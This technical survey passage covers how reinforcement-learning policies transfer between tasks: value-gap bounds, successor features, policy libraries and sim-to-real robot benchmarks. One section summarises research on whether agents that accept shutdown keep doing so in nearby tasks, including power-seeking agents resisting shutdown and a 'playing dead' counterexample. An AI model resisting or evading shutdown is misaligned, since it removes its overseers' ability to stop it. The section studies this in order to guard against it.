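In *A Theoretical Analysis*, Tao, Xu and You tested the bound on random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to half of the states. They ran 100 trials each for γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In each trial they computed the optimal policy for one random task, ran it in another and recorded the gap in the worst state.

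The proved bound exceeded the gap in every trial, and the new version was much tighter than the original, especially at large γ. Song and colleagues' measure failed to bound the gap, but they had designed it for selecting source tasks and had not proved that it would bound the gap.

A simpler rule, that the gap is at most 2D, also held in every trial. The proved bound is 2D/(1 − γ), so it was always at least 10 times the true gap at γ = 0.9, 2 times at γ = 0.5 and 1.1 times at γ = 0.1.

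Tao, Xu and You present the simpler rule as an observation that still needs a proof, and suggest it as a practical guide. However, the lamp game shows that it cannot hold for every pair of tasks. With the original distance, D is 1 and the rule allows a loss of at most 2, but the policy that keeps the same colours and buttons loses 10. The rule can also fail with the new distance. Suppose each button also led to its own room, and the rooms were so different that left was the best match for left. D would then be 1 under the new distance too, and the gap would still be 10.

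As the derivation shows, 2D limits the value lost by taking one action from the old policy and then acting optimally. In the lamp game that loss is 1, but the old policy incurs it at every step. Random tasks rarely contain two states that mirror each other, which may explain why 300 trials produced no exception.

### Choosing a simulator for a wireless network

Tao, Xu and You also tried the metric on a real wireless network serving a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. The agent's task was to allocate the network's resources among the three devices' uploads. The researchers built hundreds of candidate simulators from data recorded on the network and computed each one's distance from the real network. They then trained an agent in every simulator and ran all the resulting policies on the real network.

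*A Theoretical Analysis* reports that the largest loss of throughput relative to the best policy rose roughly in proportion to the distance. An engineer could therefore compute the distances first and train only in the closest simulators. A simpler distance based on total variation also rose with the loss but separated good simulators from bad ones less clearly. Since all the candidates were models of the same network, the test doesn't show how well the metric would compare simulators that differ more widely.

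The real network's dynamics were unknown, so the distances had to be estimated. The algorithm keeps only the states with enough recorded data, estimates their rewards and transitions, and adds every simulator state that the agent can reach from them. For 20 states, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's formula requires about 4.9 million samples of every action in every state to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the estimated distances are within 1 of their true values. The distances can be as large as 10.

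### Lipschitz bounds on optimal values

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Lecarpentier and colleagues prove a property of this kind for optimal action values, with the task as the input. For each state and action, they define a one-step mismatch between the tasks:

|R − R̄| + γ Σ V̄(s′) · |P(s′) − P̄(s′)|

Here R and P are the reward and transition probabilities in one task, R̄ and P̄ are those in the other, and V̄ is the other task's optimal value. The distance is the discounted sum of the mismatches the agent could meet from then on, assuming it always takes the action with the largest mismatch. This sum is an upper bound on the difference between the two tasks' optimal action values.

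This bound is easier to compute than the bisimulation metric because it doesn't require solving an optimal transport problem. For the same reason, it ignores how similar states are to each other. If a change of task replaced P's transition probabilities with Q's, the one-step mismatch would be 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.7 × 9.9) = 13.4, although the optimal value would change by only 0.963.

The mismatch also depends on which task supplies V̄. Either choice gives a valid upper bound on the same difference in optimal values, so Lecarpentier and colleagues use the smaller total.

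The method works when the agent has explored only part of each task. Where the agent has enough data, the method adds a margin for estimation error, and elsewhere it assumes the largest mismatch any possible task could produce. It requires γ(1 + ε) < 1, where ε is the error in the estimated transition probabilities, so at γ = 0.99, ε must be below about 0.01. With high probability, the resulting cap on an action's value is never too low, so old experience does not make the agent overlook a good action.

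Like any limit on the optimal-value difference, however, this bound says little about the value gap.

### Similarity one step at a time

Many algorithms learn action values by regression. For each observed transition, they try to predict the Bellman target, which is the reward plus γ times the current estimate of the next state's value. In *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for comparing tasks at the level of Bellman targets when reusing source data to learn on the target task.

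*Direct Knowledge Transfer for Offline Q-Learning* (Luo, Gan and Cong, 2026) helps to explain why. It splits the difference between two tasks' optimal action values into the reward difference, the effect of the different transitions, and γ times the expected difference in future values. In the single-state example, choosing A is worth 10 in the source and 8.8 in the target. The rewards account for 0.3 of the 1.2 difference, the transitions for 0 and the future values for 0.9. During learning, the estimates of future value keep changing, so no fixed correction can make source data fit the target.

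Chen and colleagues remove this dependence by replacing the source's estimate of the next state's value with the target's, then multiplying it by the ratio of that state's probability in the target to its probability in the source. Suppose an action leads to a good state with 50% probability in the source and 80% in the target. The target's current value estimates are 10 for the good state and 0 for the alternative. The method multiplies the good state's value by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the average over source data becomes 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 = 8, the same as the target's 0.8 × 10. After this correction, the two tasks' Bellman targets differ on average only by the difference in immediate reward. The agent can learn that difference from a small amount of target data if the difference follows a simple pattern.

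The method needs the probability ratios or good estimates of them, and every next state that is possible in the target must also be possible in the source. Chen and colleagues tested it in gridworlds where the source reward was the target reward plus random noise. The method learned faster than learning from the target data alone or from the two datasets merged, and merging often did worse than using the target data alone. Because these tests varied the rewards, they are weak evidence that the correction to the dynamics works.

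For fixed datasets, Luo and colleagues instead estimate the source and target values together and penalise the target's estimates for departing from a weighted average of the sources' estimates. This method does not need probability ratios.

Both papers study learning on the target task. Chen and colleagues bound "regret", the total reward lost during that learning, so their result does not bound the value gap of an old policy run on that task without further training.

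### The direction of transfer

The value gap from one task to another can be much larger than the gap in the opposite direction. For example, suppose two tasks have the same single state and γ = 0.9, and actions A and B give rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 in the source and 0 and 1 in the target. The optimal value is 10 in both tasks. Always choosing A is optimal in the source but has value 0 in the target, a loss of 10. Always choosing B is optimal in the target and has value 9 in the source, a loss of 1.

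A symmetric distance is the same in both directions, so any bound that depends only on it must allow for a loss of 10 both ways. This overstates the smaller loss at least tenfold. With the original version of the generalised metric, the distance here is 10 and the bound is 200 in each direction.

Part of the asymmetry comes from the scale of the rewards. The achievable returns range from 9 to 10 in the source and from 0 to 10 in the target, so a policy transferred in either direction loses 100% of the range. STARC's bound accounts for this by multiplying a symmetric distance by the target's range. But the asymmetry can remain after normalisation. If a third action gave a reward of 0 in both tasks, both ranges would be 10, and the losses would be 100% in one direction and 10% in the other.

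### What the measures require

The table compares the work for two tasks with 20 states and 5 actions each, ignoring constant factors. A "round" is one update of all the distances or mismatches.

| Measure | What it bounds or predicts | Required knowledge | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised metric (Tao and colleagues) | Value gap | Both tasks, or many samples from them | Around 100 million steps per round |
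| Its total variation version | Value gap, more loosely | The same, with matching states | About 2,000 steps, once |
| Whole-task distances (Song and colleagues) | Which old tasks may help; no guarantee | Both tasks | As for the generalised metric, plus a comparison of the tasks |
| Lipschitz bound (Lecarpentier and colleagues) | Optimal-value difference | What the agent has explored so far | About 2,000 steps per round |
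| Bellman-level comparison (Chen and colleagues) | Reward lost while learning | Data from both tasks and probability ratios | Depends on the learning algorithm |

The figure of 100 million comes from Song and colleagues' worst-case formula. Doubling the number of states in both tasks multiplies that figure by more than 32. If every action has only one possible outcome, moving probability becomes trivial and the computation drops to about 2,000 steps per round.

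When both tasks are fully known, computing the value gap itself takes much less work than computing the metric. Solving a task of this size takes about 2,000 steps per round, and one can then evaluate the old policy directly in the target. The metric is therefore more useful for proofs, and for ranking simulators when there is too little data from the target to solve it.

### Whether agents keep accepting shutdown

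A distance between tasks can also help predict behaviour other than earning reward. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an AI agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one task will also accept it in similar ones. They focus on shutdown because an agent has no power once it can't act, so an agent that seeks power will nearly always try to avoid being shut down. They model shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave.

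In their main definition, a task is safe if every near-optimal policy, meaning one that loses less than ε in every state, reaches shutdown within N steps on average, wherever it starts. They prove that each safe task has some threshold δ between 0 and 1 such that any task within a Hausdorff distance of δ is also safe, with N + 1 steps instead of N and ε/2 instead of ε. This holds only if every other state in the new task is more than √δ away from shutdown.

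The theorem applies to policies that are near-optimal in the new task, so it covers a policy trained on the old task only if that policy's value gap in the new task is less than ε/2. To apply the theorem, one must also know the reward function for which the agent is near-optimal, which may differ from the one its designers intended.

The condition on distance from shutdown excludes what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". In their counterexample, every transition that used to lead to shutdown leads instead to a state that looks almost the same, except that the agent can leave it with a tiny probability at each step. For γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 20 states, this probability is below 0.0005, so the agent stays there for more than 2,000 steps on average before becoming active again. Discounting makes anything after such a long delay almost worthless, so the metric places the two tasks very close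 together. Yet no near-optimal policy in the new task ever shuts down, because the change to the environment alone removes every route to real shutdown.

The definition of safety is also weak, because it permits an agent to resist shutdown for a while as long as it eventually shuts down. Adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every step would make any task safe in this sense, and for large N this would be only a small change. The threshold δ may also be too small to cover the changes that matter in practice.

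Gunter and colleagues prove a second result for a fixed policy, such as a language model, that need not be near-optimal for any reward. The states include embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent its input, and the actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, it can produce. If the model's output probabilities change smoothly with the embeddings, small changes in the inputs and in the environment's responses can reduce the probability of shutdown only at a limited rate. This result doesn't require the bisimulation metric, which would be impossible to compute over so many states. It also applies directly to a policy that developers test in one setting and then run in another, but again the changes it covers may be too small to be useful in practice.

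## Choosing among several old policies

An agent that has trained on several tasks can choose among several old policies when it faces a new target task. Trying each policy in the target and keeping the best takes time, and the agent may do better by following different policies in different states. If only the rewards differ between the tasks, the agent can calculate what every stored policy would earn in the target without running any of them. It can then combine them into a policy at least as good as the best of them. The value gap is then the optimal value in the target minus the value of the combined policy.

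### Successor features

The calculation works for rewards that are weighted sums of features, which are numbers that describe a step, such as the quantity of each good a factory produces. The weights, in this case the prices, define the task. Barreto and colleagues define the successor features of a policy as the expected discounted sum of each feature, starting from a given state and first action. Multiplying each sum by the target's weight for that feature and adding the results gives the policy's value in the target. Like occupancies, these sums don't depend on the rewards, so the agent can store them and reuse them whenever the weights change.

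If every possible transition has its own feature, the successor features are the discounted number of times the policy makes each transition, which is a form of occupancy. Most tasks need far fewer features, because a feature matters only if some task might reward it.

An agent can learn successor features with any algorithm that learns values, using each feature in place of the reward. If it doesn't know the target task's weights, it has to estimate them from the rewards it observes on that task. This is an ordinary regression problem, much easier than learning a new value function.

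In an example with a single state and γ = 0.9, action A has the features (1, 0) and action B has the features (0, 1). The agent has trained on two source tasks. One has the weights (1, 0), so the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other has the weights (0, 1). The target task has the weights (0.7, 0.3).

| Stored policy | Successor features | Value in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 10 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 7 |
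| Always B | (0, 10) | 0 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.3 = 3 |

### Generalised policy improvement

Barreto and colleagues use a rule called generalised policy improvement to combine the stored policies. For each action in the current state and each stored policy, the agent calculates the value of taking the action once and then following the policy. An action's score is the highest of its values, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. In the example, A scores 7 and B scores 0.3 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.6, so the agent chooses A.

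The combined policy can beat every policy it is built from. Suppose a third action, C, has features (0.9, 0.9). C is not the best action in either source task, so neither stored policy uses it. In the target task, C gives a reward of 0.9, so taking C once and then always choosing A scores 0.9 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.2, more than the 7 from choosing A every time. The agent faces this same comparison at every step, so it always takes C and scores 9 in total.

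The first theorem of Barreto and colleagues states that the combined policy's value is at least that of the best stored policy minus 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the estimated action values. If the estimates are exact, an agent that takes the action with the highest score, then follows the stored policy that gave that score, gets at least the value of the best stored policy. Choosing again in the next state never lowers the total, because the highest score there is at least the value of continuing with the same policy. The same holds at every later step. With inexact estimates, the agent can choose an action because its value is overestimated, and this can happen at every step. At γ = 0.9, errors of 0.1 can leave the combined policy's value up to 2 below that of the best stored policy.

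Their second theorem bounds the value gap by

(2/(1 − γ)) · (φₘₐₓ · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the weights of the target and those of source task j, and φₘₐₓ is the greatest length of any feature list. The proof joins the first theorem to the bound of 2δ/(1 − γ) for a single old policy, since the largest reward change δ is at most φₘₐₓ times the distance between the weights. Only the nearest source task matters, so an agent that has trained on tasks spread evenly over the possible weights has a guarantee for all of them.

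In the two-action example, the nearest source task has weights (1, 0), and δ is 0.3. The single-policy bound allows a gap of 6, so the optimal value could be as high as 7 + 6 = 13. Using the straight-line distance, as the theorem does, raises this limit to about 15.5. The true optimal value is 7.

Generalised policy improvement can miss a better policy that requires more than one departure from the old ones. Suppose actions A and B are available in one room, and the agent can also walk to a second room. Walking gives no reward, but staying in the second room has features (0.8, 0.8). Both stored policies would walk straight back, because the first room gives a reward of 1 per step in their source tasks. For a target with weights (0.5, 0.5), staying in the first room is worth 5, while moving to the second and staying there is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. But generalised policy improvement calculates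 the value of leaving as if the agent would follow an old policy afterwards, which gives only 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05. The agent therefore never leaves, and the value gap is 7.2 − 5 = 2.2.

### Four rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in the environment with four rooms and 12 objects. The objects belonged to three classes, and every 20,000 steps a new task began with a new random reward for each class, for a total of 250 tasks. The agent added a new set of successor features to its library for each task. Its average return was more than double that of an agent that reused whole policies, chosen at random but weighted towards the more successful ones. That agent's return was about twice that of one that learned every task from scratch. Versions that learned their own features from the first 20 tasks also did well, and seemed to reach good performance sooner than the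 version with exact features. All these agents kept learning during each task, so the returns partly reflect how fast they learned and don't isolate the value gap of the combined policy.

The second experiment came closer to measuring zero-shot transfer. A simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of 12 targets but trained on only four. During training, its return also improved on the other eight, for which it had no specialised policies. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent was also learning to predict its distance from the eight test targets. The experiment shows that four policies can combine to reach new targets, but only when the designer has chosen features that describe those targets.

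### When to train a new policy

A library grows quickly if the agent trains a policy for every task. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding one only when the target's weights are far from those of every source task. Nemecek and Parr (2021), in *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, instead compare what the stored policies earn in the target with the most that any policy could earn there. Their bound applies when the target's reward is a weighted sum of the source rewards with no negative weights. If αᵢ is the weight on source task i, Vᵢ the value in that task and πᵢ its optimal policy, then

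maxᵢ Vₜ(πᵢ) ≤ Vₜ(πₜ) ≤ Σ αᵢVᵢ(πᵢ)

The optimal value in the target task is at least the value of the best stored policy there, and at most the weighted sum of the optimal values in the source tasks. The upper bound holds because the target-optimal policy's value in the target is the weighted sum of its values in the source tasks, and in each source task it can do no better than that task's own optimal policy. This argument requires nonnegative weights, since a negative weight would reverse the inequality for its task. If the stored values are only estimates, the bounds move apart by the size of the errors.

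In the example, the lower bound is 7 and the upper bound is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, compared with 13 from the older bound. The new upper bound does not multiply a reward difference by 1/(1 − γ), so it stays useful when γ is close to 1. It is exact only if a single policy is optimal in every source task that has a positive weight. An action with the features (1, 1) would make that possible here, and always choosing it would earn 10. With only A and B, the agent can collect just one feature at each step, so it can earn at most 7.

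Under Nemecek and Parr's rule, the agent trains a new policy if the difference between the two bounds, divided by the lower bound, exceeds a chosen threshold. Here the ratio is 3/7, or 43%. With a threshold of 10%, the agent would train a new policy even though always choosing A is already optimal.

A third source task can prevent this waste. Suppose the agent has also trained on the weights (0.5, 0.5), where the optimal value is 5. The target is 0.4 times the first source task plus 0.6 times the new one, which gives an upper bound of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. This equals the lower bound, which proves that always choosing A is optimal. Several combinations of source tasks may produce the same target, and each gives a valid upper bound. Nemecek and Parr find the lowest bound with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints.

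The ratio has the same weakness as a value gap divided by the optimal value. Adding 10 to every reward in the original example lowers the ratio to 2.8%, so the agent reuses its old policy, although the possible loss is still 3.

Nemecek and Parr tested the rule in a grid with four sections, each with three equally long paths and an object on every path. Each of the 12 base tasks gave a reward of 2 for one of the objects and 1 for reaching the goal. Nemecek and Parr created 1,573 more tasks by averaging the rewards of two to five base tasks, and gave these to the agent in random order. With a threshold of 10%, the agent avoided training about two thirds of the new policies. Their upper bound was also much tighter than the older one, even though they calculated the older one from the weights of every task met so far and their own from the smaller library.

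The savings varied with the environment. In a second grid, where the reward depended on the terrain, a threshold of just 1% cut the number of stored policies by about a third, because many tasks had nearly the same optimal policy. With a simulated robot arm, the best stored policies were already close to optimal, and adding more barely helped. The agent could not detect this because the upper bound was too loose, so it would have trained many policies for little benefit. For convenience, Nemecek and Parr trained all the policies beforehand and calculated which ones the rule would have skipped. They also supplied the features and ignored estimation errors when applying the rule. Those errors could matter more in a harder environment.

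*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) extends two-sided bounds to other ways of combining rewards. For instance, if the target's reward at each step is the smallest of the source rewards, an action's optimal value in the target is at most the smallest of its optimal values in the source tasks. If the target's reward is the largest of the source rewards, the action's optimal value is at least the largest of those values. These limits need no further training and suggest a zero-shot policy, which chooses the action with the highest combined value. The paper also bounds that policy's value gap, but calculating this bound requires solving another reinforcement learning task, so it isn't a quick test like Nemecek and Parr's rule.

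### Building a library that covers every task

Nemecek and Parr's agent does not choose its tasks. An engineer who can choose the training tasks would prefer a small library, called a convex coverage set, that contains an optimal policy for every possible set of weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) proves that generalised policy improvement over such a library is optimal for every task whose reward is a weighted sum of the features, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The value gap is then zero, provided that the stored policies and successor features are exact and the dynamics stay the same.

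To build the library, they adapt an algorithm called optimistic linear support, from research on agents with several competing objectives. It relies on the fact that a fixed policy's value changes along a straight line as the weights change. If we plot the value of the best stored policy against the weights, the graph consists of straight segments that meet at corners, where a different policy becomes the best. The optimal value is the highest of all such lines, including those of policies not yet in the library, so its graph can only bend upwards. Within a segment, the shortfall between the two graphs is therefore largest at one of the ends. The algorithm only has to check the corners, and it proceeds as follows:

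1. Train a policy for each task that rewards a single feature.
2. Find the corners, and at each one calculate an upper bound on the optimal value.
3. Train on the corner where this bound exceeds the best stored value by the most, and add the policy if it improves on the library.
4. Repeat until no corner is left to check.

The upper bound is the same as Nemecek and Parr's. The earlier single-state example shows how the algorithm works when action C has the features (0.8, 0.8). Training on the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) produces one policy that always chooses A and another that always chooses B. These policies are equally good at the weights (0.5, 0.5), which is the first corner.

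| Corner | Best stored value | Upper bound | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 8 | 9.2 | 8 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 8 | 9.2 | 8 |

Training at the first corner adds the policy that always chooses C. This creates two new corners, where C has the same value as A and as B. Training at these corners finds no better policy, so the algorithm stops after five rounds. It ends with three policies that cover every possible set of weights. The two unsuccessful rounds were necessary because the upper bound of 9.2 did not rule out a better policy.

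The library is often useful before it is complete. In one test, a submarine in a grid traded the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it. After three rounds, generalised policy improvement over the three stored policies reproduced every policy in the full coverage set. With a simulated robot arm, five rounds were enough, and other methods had not matched the result after three times as many rounds. But in a four-room environment, a competing method that always trains on the reward for which its library does worst had the better library for the first five rounds. It then stopped improving, while Alegre and colleagues' method continued to improve. An engineer who can train only a handful of policies might therefore prefer the competing method.

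A full coverage set is often too large to build, because its size tends to grow exponentially with the number of features. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of stored policies by also training a meta-policy, which chooses the weights for generalised policy improvement in each state. These weights can differ from the target task's own. In the two-room example, weights of (−1, −1) in the first room make the agent leave, since leaving delays both features, and weights of (0.5, 0.5) in the second room make it stay. The two old policies then earn the optimal 7.2, whereas ordinary generalised policy improvement earns 5. They prove that their method finds a set of policies and a meta-policy that together solve every task with a weighted-sum reward. The meta-policy must also be trained, although this is often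 easier than training a policy over the original actions.

### When the dynamics differ as well

*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) identifies two premises behind this kind of transfer. The dynamics must be fixed, and a single agent must make all the decisions. If the dynamics change, the same policy collects different amounts of each feature, so the agent compares its old policies using stored successor features that are no longer correct.

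*A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) treats the old successor features as noisy measurements of the new ones and corrects them with data from the target task. In one test, an agent that had learned to balance a half-metre pole had to balance a three-metre one. After 1,000 observations of the target task, the corrected features led to better results than two other ways of adapting the old ones. The paper also bounds the loss from generalised policy improvement when both rewards and dynamics change, but the bound contains the target task's optimal values, so calculating it requires solving that task first.

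In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that depends only on the weights, the differences in dynamics and the estimation error. They assume that the transition probabilities, like the rewards, are weighted sums of known features. Wind or friction, for example, could determine the dynamics weights. For each stored policy, the agent learns a table of numbers that it can combine with any reward and dynamics weights to estimate the policy's value in a new task immediately. The estimate is inexact because it uses the target's dynamics for the first step and the source's dynamics for every step after that.

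Let w be the target's reward weights and wᵢ those of source task i, and let κᵢ be an upper limit on the summed absolute difference between their next-state probabilities. The value gap of the combined policy is at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · [φₘₐₓ · minᵢ(‖w − wᵢ‖ + κᵢ‖wᵢ‖/(1 − γ)) + γφₘₐₓ‖w‖ · maxᵢ κᵢ/(1 − γ)² + e]

where e accounts for errors in the learned table. If all the dynamics are the same, every κᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to the second theorem of Barreto and colleagues.

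The term with the minimum limits the gap between the best stored policy and the optimal one. A single source task with similar rewards and dynamics is enough to make it small, however unsuitable the other policies are. The term with the maximum limits errors in the estimates the agent uses to choose between policies. One dissimilar source task can make this term large, because generalised policy improvement takes the highest estimate, which can come from any stored policy.

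Suppose an agent can cross a bridge or take a longer way round. In the target task, the far half of the bridge is icy, and anyone who starts across will slide off and earn nothing. One stored policy comes from a task with the same ice, and its estimate for the way round is 5, which is correct. Another comes from a task with a dry bridge, and its estimate for crossing is 8, because the first step is safe in both tasks and the estimate treats the rest of the bridge as dry. The agent chooses the action with the higher estimate and steps onto the bridge, even though its library contains the right policy.

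Adding a policy can weaken the guarantee here, which cannot happen when the dynamics are shared and the values are exact. Let γ be 0.9 and let the weights and the longest feature list have length 1, so that returns lie between −10 and 10. If the library contains only a source task identical to the target, and the table is exact, the bound is zero. Adding a second source task with κ = 0.01, meaning that at most one transition in 200 leads somewhere else, raises the bound to 18, little better than the trivial bound of 20. The bound is this large because it contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, one power more than in the simulation lemma. An agent that knows the dynamics weights could avoid the problem by leaving dissimilar source tasks out of the comparison.

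Nikulski and colleagues tested their method in a grid of three rows and four columns, with one exit worth 1 and another worth −1. Each step carried a small penalty, and the agent sometimes slipped sideways. The full method trained on four tasks, combining two step penalties with two probabilities of moving as intended. They then tested it on 620 combinations of penalty and probability, nearly all of them new, and gave the agent the correct weights for each. They compared it with an existing method that trained on the same four tasks but does not represent the dynamics, and with two restricted variants trained on two tasks each. The table gives the average error in the estimated action values and the policy accuracy, which is the share of states in which the agent picks the optimal action.

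| Method | What varied in training | Average value error | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Step cost and slipping | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Existing method | Step cost and slipping | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Reward-only variant | Step cost | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Dynamics-only variant | Slipping | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The dynamics-only variant had the worst value estimates but the second-best policy accuracy. An error in a value changes the agent's choice only if it changes which action scores highest. The step cost never varied for this variant, and an agent that misjudges the cost of every step will probably misjudge all the actions in a state by similar amounts. An agent that misjudges how often it slips, by contrast, may misjudge which route is safer. A bound based on the size of value errors would therefore rank these two variants in the wrong order.

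Policy accuracy also differs from return, so these percentages do not measure the value gap. The agent chooses actions in only nine squares, so one wrong choice anywhere lowers the accuracy by about a tenth. Next to the exit worth −1, such a mistake could lose most of the achievable return, while in a square that the agent never enters it would lose nothing. Where two actions are equally good, picking the one that the reference policy doesn't use counts as an error but loses no return. Nikulski and colleagues measured return in a separate test, in which the agents had to estimate the weights from experience during their first 50 steps. The full method adapted quickly in every test environment, the other transfer methods did so in only some, and an agent learning from scratch hardly improved in that time.

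## From simulator to real machine

Robotics engineers often treat a simulator as the source task and a physical robot as the target. A robot learns slowly on real hardware and can damage itself, whereas a simulator can run many attempts at once. To find out how well results carry over, researchers run paired evaluations, in which each policy attempts the same tasks in the simulator and on the robot. They compare the two success rates and check whether the policies that do best in simulation also do best on the robot.

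### Five policies on one arm

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tests five policies on a low-cost robot arm and in a simulation of the arm and its surroundings. Four of the policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The fifth is an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes control code and uses one of the other four policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. None of the five had trained on real data from this setup. Each attempted the same 45 layouts in both settings, with tasks such as placing one object between two others.

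| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The last column is the same-policy difference. The value gap is unknown because nobody has an optimal policy for the real arm. Computing one would require an exact model of the arm's dynamics, and a policy trained on the arm itself might still not be optimal.

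The results put limits on each policy's loss. The agent succeeded in 64% of the real trials and Galaxea in 53%, so Galaxea's success rate is at least 11 percentage points below the best achievable rate, ignoring sampling error. It is at most 47 points below, since no policy can exceed 100%.

Some of this loss has nothing to do with transfer. A perfect policy could plausibly succeed in every layout in both settings, because Hickok checked that the arm can grasp every object and that every layout leaves enough room. Compared with such a policy, Galaxea loses 33 points in simulation and 47 on the robot. The switch to the robot added only 13 (the figures are rounded), so most of the loss comes from imperfect training. GR00T N1.7 loses 76 points on the robot, 31 of them from the switch.

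The five policies ranked in the same order in both settings, but 45 trials are too few to be sure of that ranking. On the robot, π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by a single trial. The agent solved ten layouts that Galaxea failed and failed five that Galaxea solved, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### Choosing a policy by its simulated score

An engineer who only wants to pick the best policy needs the right ranking more than accurate success rates. In 2020, Kadian and colleagues proposed measuring this with a sim-to-real correlation coefficient, the correlation between policies' scores in simulation and in reality. The 2024 paper that introduced SIMPLER, a simulator for testing robot-arm policies, added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, one finds the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference between its real success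 rate and theirs. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies.

The MMRV puts an upper limit on a restricted kind of value gap. Suppose an engineer tests N policies in simulation and runs the winner on the robot. The loss is how much worse the winner performs on the robot than the best of the N policies would. If the winner is not the best, the simulator has ranked these two policies in the wrong order, so each adds at least the loss to the sum that is divided by N to give the MMRV. The loss is therefore at most N/2 times the MMRV. In Hickok's test the MMRV was zero, but its 95% confidence interval reached 0.169, which would allow a loss of up to 42 points.

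*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 trials on a real arm. It tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with changes to the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. The SIMPLER simulator does not support changes to the objects. The rank correlation in the table is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

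| Simulator | Average rank correlation | Average MMRV | How often the simulated winner was best on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 kinds of change |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |

The correlations vary far more than the values in the last column. When the wording changed, SIMPLER's rank correlation was only 0.2, but π0.5 still came first both in SIMPLER and on the robot. When the appearance changed, π0.5 came first in REALM, but GR00T N1.7 was best on the robot. REALM's MMRV for that change was 0.046, so choosing π0.5 would have lost at most 11.5 points.

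Results are less favourable on the benchmark introduced in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models that appear on both its simulated and its real leaderboard. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards was 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure of performance. But only six tasks are comparable across the leaderboards, so the low figures partly reflect different tasks. Eight of the nine models also succeeded in fewer than 5% of their real trials, so a few lucky successes could change their order. π0.5 had the highest success rate of the nine on both leaderboards. On the six comparable tasks, progress dropped most between simulator and robot when models had to align objects precisely or handle complex contact, as in hanging mugs or inserting tubes.

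Simulators built from scans of real scenes have predicted real performance better. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, recreated six real scenes from short videos and ran each policy 20 times per scene on the robot. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was at least 0.81 in every scene. On LIBERO, a popular hand-built benchmark, nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some did well on the robot and others did poorly. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 for picking up objects, but its real scores come from another project's 752 tasks rather than from paired trials.

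Fine-tuning policies on a few simulated demonstrations can make a simulator more predictive. In *A Practical Recipe*, it raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the changes that hurt the policies most in simulation no longer matched those that hurt them most on the robot, possibly because the policies had overfitted to the simulator.

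Hickok advises reading simulated success as an upper bound on real success, but other studies found higher success on the real robot than in simulation. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies trained only on real data succeeded in 50% and 55% of real trials but 41% and 43.5% of simulated ones. In *DREAM* (2026), three policies kept their order on both tasks, but their simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below their real success. For a policy trained on real data, the robot is the source task and the simulator is the target, so a drop in the simulator is unsurprising. Hickok's advice is therefore safer for policies trained in simulation, like those in Hickok's study.

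*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses the difference between real and simulated outcomes on a few paired trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. Galaxea, for example, scored about 61% on Hickok's full set of 916 simulated episodes. Subtracting its paired difference of 13 points gives an estimate of about 47% for the robot, if the 45 paired layouts are representative. The correction is most reliable when the difference is similar from trial to trial, even if it is large.

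### Errors in physics and errors in images

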